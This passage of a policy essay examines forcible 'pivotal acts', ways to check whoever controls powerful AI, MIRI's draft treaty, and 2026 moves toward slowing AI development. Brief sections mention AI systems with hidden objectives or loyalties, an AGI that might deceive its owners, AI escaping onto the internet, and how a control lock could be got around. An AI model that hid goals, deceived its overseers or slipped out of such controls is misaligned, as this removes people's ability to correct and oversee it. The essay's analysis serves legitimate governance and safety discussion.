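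The promise would be more believable if the company gave something up to make it, before gaining an overwhelming lead. For example, the company could give other people a veto, which someone planning to cheat would be reluctant to do. But it is hard to find a veto that would still work once the company has that lead.

### Safeguards that have to outlast the victory

Splitting authority, so that the AI acts only if several parties agree, could make abuse less likely. Suppose there are three parties, and each has a 20% chance of being willing to abuse the power. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three are willing is 0.8%. If one of them chose the other two for their loyalty, the chance could be close to 20%. Splitting authority also makes legitimate action harder. If each party would independently approve a necessary act 90% of the time, all three would approve it only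 about 73% of the time.

The protection from dividing keys among several parties depends on what the keys control. In the United States, launching a nuclear missile takes more than one officer, but the officers check that the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. The president can give the order alone. If a company's leaders could change the AI by themselves, the other keyholders would be in a similar position to the officers. Shared control could survive a decisive strategic advantage only if the AI couldn't run without every key and no party could build a way around that requirement.

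The best keyholders would be those with the most to lose from abuse, such as rival governments. But China would be very unlikely to turn its key to let an American company destroy Chinese AI projects, and if it did agree, the act would no longer be forced on China. A group acting against everyone else's wishes therefore has to choose keyholders from its own side.

Rules built into the AI look more durable because they don't depend on outsiders being strong. If the AI refuses to help its owners rule the world, they can't rule it, however weak everyone else has become. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AIs to refuse to help with coups. Publishing the rules would let other people object to them and test whether the AI follows them.

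However, whoever can retrain the AI can remove the rules. The AI could refuse to help with that too, but then its owners couldn't correct it if the rules turned out to contain a mistake. An AI that won't help a small group overpower governments also won't carry out a forcible pivotal act. To allow the act, its makers would have to write an exception that covers almost exactly what a person planning a coup would ask for.

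Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties and check whether the published rules are the real ones. Their findings depend heavily on their access. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. This is encouraging for auditors whom a company gives that kind of access. OpenAI recently brought in outside evaluators, whom Zvi describes in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded".

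But auditors only report, and somebody else has to act on their findings. If an audit found a problem before a company had an overwhelming lead, a court or government could stop the company. Afterwards, the auditors could still report that the company had broken its promise, but people would probably already know. The company could also stop letting the auditors in.

Expiry dates have long been used to check emergency power. The Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator in a crisis, normally for no more than six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave up the office as expected. Then Sulla took it with an army behind him and no time limit, though he eventually resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and senators killed him a few weeks later. The early dictators had led citizens who wanted to go home, but Sulla and Caesar had soldiers who were loyal to them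 personally. A leader with AIs loyal to him alone would be in the same position as Sulla and Caesar.

A company that promised to give up its power by a set date could make the promise harder to break by designing the AI to stop unless outsiders renewed its permission every month. The company's power would then end by default, rather than continue until the company chose to give it up. The lock might still work after the company gained a decisive strategic advantage if the company couldn't copy the AI onto machines without the lock, though a company with the world's best engineers and hackers probably could. A set date also conflicts with the purpose of the act, which has to keep dangerous projects stopped until somebody solves alignment. If that takes thirty years, a two-year limit would let those projects restart long before then.

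The holder could instead destroy the capability after using it. South Africa did something like this when it gave up its most powerful weapons. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and announced this in 1993. International inspectors examined the sites and records and accounted for the uranium.

Inspectors could watch the company delete the model and still not know whether another copy existed. The engineers would remember how to build it. The company might also keep whatever the AI had already made or found out, such as new weapons, a great deal of money, or ways into other countries' computers. If deletion did leave the company as weak as everyone else, nobody would be able to stop the next dangerous project, so destroying the AI makes sense only if some other arrangement for stopping such projects is ready.

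All of these safeguards would need to be in place before the act, because the company could refuse them afterwards. But before the act, the company would be racing rivals, with perhaps only months to spare, and it might see time spent designing locks and choosing keyholders as giving a more reckless rival more time.

### Fingerprints on the future

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares responds to people who ask whether a small part of humanity should get so much control. He would prefer a healthy worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he thinks that whoever happens to be in the right place will have to prevent a catastrophe, but he says it is morally imperative that they don't directly decide how the future goes.

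Under his plan, the group first ends the immediate danger from AI, then hands the question of what to do with the future back to some process that leaves room for moral growth. The group should make no lasting decisions before the danger is over. He asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had fixed their morals permanently. Most people today would think that a tragedy, and later generations may think the same if we fix ours.

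Soares is fairly confident that people who solved alignment would do this well. They would have plenty of time, and researchers have already made progress on how to hand over the decision. He also thinks anyone competent and sane enough to save the world is more likely to see why they shouldn't rule it. The serious alignment researchers he knows take it for granted that no person or nation should dominate the future.

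This may describe his colleagues accurately, but they may not be the ones in charge. The strongest AIs belong to large companies that have investors, executives and governments to please. The OpenAI emails also count against his argument. Everyone in that dispute was worried about dictatorship, and several of them were unusually good at building AI. Their good intentions still didn't settle who could be trusted with control. Selfish people might also move first, as Seth Herd fears.

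Soares seems to want a neutral procedure for letting values develop, but one commenter said there isn't one. If the group handed the future to a worldwide vote, it would have to decide whether each person or each country gets a vote, whether children count, and whether a majority can overrule everyone else. These choices could lead to very different futures, and the group would make them using its own values. The commenter didn't think this was a disaster but wanted people to admit it.

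A defender of Soares replied that people tend to agree more as they learn more, at least about important matters such as slavery. Many other disagreements are about how people want to live their own lives, and in a universe with enormous resources they could live differently without conflict. This makes the choice of procedure less frightening, but the group would still have to choose one.

*De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint*, an essay on the EA Forum, goes further than the commenter and objects to any single set of values dominating the future. Its reasons are partly practical, in that you probably won't be the person whose values win, and small differences in values could lead to a future you'd hate. It argues that having no AGI with unlimited ambitions would be better than having one that faithfully served somebody.

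The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar worry, that people working on alignment want too much control over the values that guide the future. He points out that our values include tolerance, pluralism and helpfulness towards people with different values. Someone who acted on them would leave other people a lot of room to live by their own values. That is probably the most attractive version of what Soares wants. The power holder's values would still shape the future, though in a much better way than Caesar's would.

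Soares mainly tells a well-meaning group how to behave. His advice gives outsiders no way to recognise such a group, or to stop a group that ignores it.

### Who gets the best hacking models?

Nobody has a decisive strategic advantage today, but a few companies control AI models that are unusually good at breaking into computers. How they share these models is a small, real example of the same problem.

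At first Anthropic alone decided who could use its Claude Mythos Preview model. In April 2026 it judged the model too dangerous for public release and gave it to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. The first partners in this scheme, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Google and Apple. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The initial group had no Indian members. An Indian industry association, which could do little more than ask for access, reportedly wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies maintain software used around the world, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

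On 12 June the American government issued an export control order, and Anthropic abruptly disabled its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations have Mythos 5, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and shared the details of its first users with the authorities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, according to Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted for the time being.

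This shows that a government can still overrule a leading AI company within hours, so Anthropic has far less power than a company would have after a pivotal act. It also shows how few people make the decision. An Indian bank that needed the model to protect itself had no say in the decision at either Anthropic or the Commerce Department.

Anthropic now runs a verification programme for the latest version, Mythos 5.2, with tiers that determine which security work each organisation may do. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that eligible security teams in the American public sector could use the model on a government cloud service. People who know the systems must still confirm each flaw and approve each repair, which checks the model's work but not Anthropic's choice of customers. Some earlier participants reported at least 129,000 confirmed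 flaws in four months by their own count, but Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

Restricted access can still allow offensive use. The Indian Express cites a *Financial Times* report from June that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, an American spy agency, to help the agency use Mythos for offensive operations. India's cybersecurity agency now has access too, but it is testing the model only on small datasets to avoid exposing sensitive information to a system it doesn't control.

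There is a good case for these restrictions. If everyone had the models, criminals would too, and the defenders might not finish their repairs in time. Several companies also have strong models, so none of them has the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks China may be stealing American models and may have fuller access to them than the American government does (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

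The legal rules are harder to defend. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the American arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the government hadn't published. Outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Yudkowsky preferred law to private force mainly because law is predictable, but people can't plan around rules they aren't able to read.

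The government's Super Intelligence Force began work in October with a 120-day clock and told AI labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 4 November, its vice chair promised to set out within "the next week or two" the laws that apply to AI labs (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). He said he wanted Americans to have confidence in the companies, and warned that Congress might otherwise write a law that killed the industry.

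Most of the promised checks are voluntary. In an accord signed at the White House in September, leading AI companies agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have complied, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. President Trump called the accord morally binding. If a company ignored the committee, the accord alone wouldn't let anyone force it to comply.

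A binding federal law would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Wiblin expects a veto to block a strong AI bill, even after the Democrats' large gains in November. He sees signs that some narrower measures might get enough votes, including compulsory incident reports to Congress and legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Whistleblowers are one of the best defences against a secret plan to seize power, as long as the companies still employ people who would find out about it.

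## Could many actors bring about the halt together?

Most safeguards against abuse need outsiders who are still strong enough to enforce them. If many governments and companies brought about a halt together, those outsiders would still exist afterwards. Critch has argued for this joint approach since 2022, partly because he thinks planning a forcible pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out.

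*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asks readers to imagine hiring people for a project that plans a pivotal act. The staff would have to tolerate a very adversarial stance towards the rest of the world, making it hard to work in good faith with other institutions. They would also find it harder to trust each other as the project grew and people came and went, because a new employee who disagreed with the plan might look like a traitor. If the group eventually got a powerful AI, its members would want to "finally make a difference" and would feel pressure to act before competitors could stop them or defend themselves.

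Competitors would probably find out, because employees change jobs and talk. They would then fear for their hardware and their own safety, and would try harder to build AGI first.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are close to AGI. Alder is careful. Birch has a 30% chance of finishing first if it is careful too, and a 60% chance if it hurries. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hurried one 30%. Birch's leaders value winning safely at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. If Alder wins safely, they value being left alone at 60 and being shut down at 10. The first two rows of the table give the average value of each choice to Birch.

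| | Birch is careful | Birch hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Birch expects Alder to leave it alone | 64.8 | 63.6 |
| Birch expects Alder to shut it down | 33.3 | 45.6 |
| Chance of a catastrophe | 10% | 22% |

Birch does slightly better by being careful if it expects Alder to leave it alone. If it learns that Alder plans to shut it down, it does much better by hurrying. The chance of a catastrophe then more than doubles, although Alder hasn't acted yet.

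But a small change in one value would alter this result. If Birch valued being left alone at 50 instead of 60, it would hurry anyway. Real companies also seem to race and distrust one another without anyone announcing a pivotal act, as OpenAI's founders did when they worried about DeepMind. Giving up such plans might therefore reduce the pressure to race by less than Critch hopes.

Some of his readers accepted that these harms were real but thought he had no alternative. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that it does little good to call something the UN's job if you can't get the UN to care. Another questioned whether anyone had to stop the other projects, since a leading project with a safe AI could develop vaccines, help rivals negotiate, and threaten to shut down only those AIs that attacked people. This would violate far fewer norms than a pre-emptive attack. The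 reader later admitted that a careful project might lose its lead to less careful ones, and then couldn't protect anyone for long.

Treating the subject as taboo also has a downside, because a group that decides it has to act may rush into a plan that nobody has criticised. A commenter on Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, thought that many people who believe a pivotal act is necessary are afraid to say so. Critch mostly objected to people who intend such an act, and to people who joke about melting chip factories in a way that leaves listeners unsure whether they mean it. People can analyse pivotal acts in public without planning one.

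### What the AI companies say they intend

Critch was relieved that successful AI companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to share the plan. He said that every successful research group he had talked to was unconvinced by the argument for it. This is one person's report from 2022, but some public statements support it. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to nearly the opposite of a forcible pivotal act. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it.

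Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described something closer to one. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy. MIRI's researchers cite the essay as an example of plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". The plan relies on governments and export controls rather than a company attacking its competitors, though that difference might not reassure the coalition's adversaries.

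More recently, OpenAI has said it would rather give up superintelligence altogether than sacrifice human control to create it, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language article from December 2026.

Public statements are weak evidence, because a company planning an attack would hide it. It is more reassuring that these companies have thousands of employees, many of whom have worked for more than one. A company would find it hard to keep such a plan secret for years, though this would get easier if AIs replaced most of the staff.

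### Emergency tools

Critch accepts some uses of force. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware quickly in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely. He calls this Idea A. He rejects Idea B, that the companies developing AGI should be the ones planning to build these tools.

Similarly, a city might want a public fire brigade that can break down doors, but not want one shop planning to break down its competitors' doors. The brigade has no stake in which shop survives, and the shops can learn its rules and complain if it breaks them. Critch also finds it frightening to let an AGI carry out such an attack, or even recommend one, because the AGI might be deceiving its owners.

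Idea A would still involve force, because the irresponsible country in Critch's example presumably wouldn't agree to have its hardware disabled. The tools would also be dangerous if the wrong people got hold of them. Yudkowsky thought the whole idea was obviously impossible in real life, and he replied to it with his dare to get gain-of-function research banned.

### An immune system for AI

Two months later, Critch argued that many actors together might achieve what others wanted from a single act. He agrees with Yudkowsky that any one actor powerful enough to make the world safe from AGI would itself be dangerous, and concludes that nobody should try to do it alone. Humanity may still need a large change of course, which he calls a pivotal outcome, but many institutions could bring it about in separate steps. He calls this a pivotal process.

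Critch's example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could physically shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in different countries. Critch thinks the process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and more practical because it wouldn't keep alarming everyone else or require a laboratory full of people willing to break into other people's property. The head of a technology company might reasonably worry that such employees would one day turn on the company too.

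Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking Critch to describe the world dictatorship that would run the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". People can't tell whether Critch's proposal is less scary until he describes it more specifically.

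This criticism is partly unfair, because Critch had set aside whether the immune system would be enough. He wanted to illustrate how people might bring about a large change, whatever it was. The proposal also doesn't obviously need a world dictatorship. Countries agree on common safety standards for aircraft, and each enforces them on its own territory. But a country can stay out of an aviation agreement without endangering everyone on Earth. If one careless AI project could kill everybody, somebody would have to deal with a country that refused to join, and Critch's example doesn't explain who or how.

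Commenters with experience in computer security raised more practical problems. Nobody knows how to recognise a rogue AI from its network traffic, or how to distinguish it reliably from criminals, spies or researchers testing a system's defences. If the system were quick to act and monitored a billion computers, a false alarm rate of only one in a million per year would lead it to disable a thousand innocent machines every year. A person could review every alarm first, but that might make the system too slow. A more cautious system could also miss a real rogue AI. The operators would have to keep updating the system as AI improved, and an attacker could tamper with the updates. One commenter asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China.

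Another commenter disliked ruling out acts in favor of processes. He expected that something fairly local and sudden would be necessary, though perhaps less extreme than melting every GPU. He also worried that flaws would be harder to see in a plan with many steps and participants, and that committees would slow down the most careful projects while careless ones carried on. He compared this to American regulators holding back COVID tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but did much more harm by limiting testing.

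Someone else replied that the strict definition of a pivotal act biases people in the other direction, because it leaves out small changes, such as persuading another fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, even though enough of them might shift the whole system. The two mostly disagree about how suddenly the danger will arrive. If the danger builds up over many years, small changes have time to accumulate.

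Critch still has a good point. A country that helped write a rule knows what it forbids and what will happen if somebody breaks it, so it has less reason to fear a surprise attack. Gradual steps also let countries find out whether their rivals keep promises while the stakes are low. If one of them cheats on an early agreement to report its chips, the others can stop before giving up anything important. Even a country that never agreed would get warnings and a chance to change its mind, which it wouldn't get in a surprise attack. But it would still face a threat of enforcement that it hadn't consented to.

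### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty detailed enough for readers to ask Yudkowsky's questions about it. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely, which might take decades. People could keep using today's AI, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The United States and China would lead the halt described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). They would be the first and perhaps only members of an Executive Council, which would make decisions unanimously. A technical body under the council would carry out inspections and update the limits as AI changed.

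The treaty would mainly control hardware, because chips are much easier to find than software. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, while intelligence agencies and police looked for existing ones. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s into a monitored datacenter, where inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

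The limits on training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations used:

- below 10^22 operations, anyone could train an AI without permission;
- between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and would have to let inspectors see their code and data;
- above 10^24, training would be illegal.

Sixteen H100s, each doing about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A small unmonitored cluster therefore couldn't easily train a large model. The upper limit is strict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computation, and that training OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took more than ten times as much.

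The treaty would also restrict research, which MIRI admits is normally a bad idea. It argues that each year developers need only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same ability. If that continued, one H100 chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and an ordinary home computer could do the same work after about three and a half to five years. Governments would then have to monitor people's homes or give up enforcing the treaty. To prevent this, the treaty would forbid some work on better training methods and more efficient chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

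A country suspected of cheating would have five days to answer questions. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members could also act against countries outside the treaty, starting with export controls, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Cyber or military attacks would be allowed only in emergencies or after everything else had failed. The attackers would have to explain their reasons publicly, minimise other harm and stop once the dangerous project stopped. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

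So the treaty includes the force that Yudkowsky said Critch was hiding, but countries would know in advance what would provoke it. To leave, a member would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

### Could such a treaty work?

MIRI's researchers say that the political will for this agreement doesn't exist. They also list its downsides, including the loss of beneficial AI, the American lead and some trade secrets. In the introduction to an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters admit that they aren't policymakers or experts in international law.

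The United States and China would have to trust each other's inspectors, and they have struggled even to hold a useful conversation about AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks at the first official talks in Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Carnegie thinks a grand bargain to end their AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable, and MIRI's proposal would go further than most grand bargains.

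The council's unanimity rule is another weakness. The council approves short-notice inspections and confirms violations, so the United States or China could apparently block a decision against itself. This veto probably makes the treaty easier for both powers to accept than the Baruch Plan was for the Soviets, but the main protection against cheating by either is that the other would find out through its own spies and leave the treaty.

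Some countries might never join the treaty. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. The team says in a later post that the treaty could still work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter or detect most projects elsewhere. This is plausible while AI needs huge numbers of rare chips. The approach would fail if someone found a much cheaper way to build superintelligence, and the treaty's ban on research would be hard to enforce against people outside it.

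Some critics also want a clearer plan for ending the halt. MIRI suggests conditions such as years of successful alignment research and broad expert agreement that the methods work, but leaves the details to world leaders.

Yudkowsky responds to fears of a worldwide tyranny by arguing that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he adds that a rule against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal datacenter would, for nearly everyone, add very little to what the law already forbids.

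Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today only nine do. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted five existing nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea left. A similar spread of superintelligence projects would be a disaster if Yudkowsky is right that one careless project could kill everyone.

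He might answer that a bomb protects the country that owns it, while a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its owners too. Governments that believed this would have much less reason to cheat, but those that didn't might have more reason than they ever had with nuclear weapons, because they would expect a decisive strategic advantage. The treaty's chances therefore depend heavily on how many leaders believe the warning.

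MIRI doesn't deny that governments could abuse powers to track chips and monitor researchers, but it argues that the alternative is worse, since a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. The treaty would also avoid creating a singleton, because the United States and China could each still resist the other. Everyone else would have less protection. Unless the council admitted more members, a French company or an Indian university would have to follow rules that those two governments could change without French or Indian agreement.

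### Steps towards a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down deliberately, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them, John Schulman, wanted the companies to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

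On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours. This gives Critch's argument some support, because the other companies publicly agreed when one proposed that they all slow down together. If it had instead announced a plan to disable its competitors, it would have frightened them.

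Agreeing was easy for the AI rivals, though, because it didn't commit them to much. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a joint slowdown.

Companies did slow some of their own work. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in September and later resumed. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company wanted stronger safeguards first, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost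 time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

Six weeks is about a quarter of the six-month American lead that MIRI estimated in 2025. One company can wait six weeks, but stopping for years while its competitors continued would be much harder.

Amodei now wants Congress to require such restraint. His proposals include risk assessments before each new training run, independent audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous models. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. If a company takes 120 days to develop each model and uses the previous one from the start, a 90-day wait could stretch this to as much as 210 days, reducing its output from about three models a year to fewer than two. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because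 engineers could keep working with older models.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal the same day. They want to limit how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence may be. Regulators or companies could raise the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to prove that its safeguards work before moving to the next level, starting with people's ability to see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. MIRI's count of training operations is easier to compare but is a weaker measure of how capable a model is. According to UA.News, OpenAI didn't explain what role governments should play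 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Even willing companies may need a law before they can act together. Competitors who agree to slow down could be accused of running a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

Not everyone trusts the companies' motives. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect large companies by burdening small ones. Slower development might also save the companies money, since each new generation of models costs more to train. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, while people are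 arguing about AI rules in public. The companies can benefit from the rules and still be right about the danger. Axios reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Governments have moved more slowly. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before a November trip that the two sides would take it forward in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and creating a direct channel to report serious incidents. Britain's prime minister,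 Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to ensure humans always control AI, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supports him.

The table shows who could enforce each step if somebody ignored it.

| Step | What it would do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Develop tools for a joint slowdown | Nobody, it is a request |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Stop some training for a time | Only OpenAI |
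| US-China dialogue, agreed in September | Exchange information and report incidents | Nobody has announced any penalties |
| White House accord, September | Create safety teams and hire auditors | Nobody, it is voluntary |
| Anthropic's delay, November to January | Postpone one model's training | Only Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposals, November | Require audits and waiting periods | The government, if Congress passes a law |
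| Burnham's proposed pact | Keep humans in control of AI | Nobody yet |

None of these steps legally requires a company to slow down. Axios reported that the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays brought "no new laws, no real enforcement", while the models kept improving. The American government forced Anthropic to disable two models in June, but it acted alone, and its order concerned who could use them.

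MIRI expects a treaty to begin with small steps too. In its plan, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They negotiate limits on training only after that. The incident channel would be part of the second stage, but the aims Bessent described don't include any limits. Critch expected companies to persuade doubtful governments by showing them what AI could do. By late 2026, the heads of the leading companies were asking for rules themselves, and the American government still hadn't agreed to impose them. Even if Congress passed Amodei's proposals, Chinese companies could carry on unless there was a matching Chinese law or a treaty.
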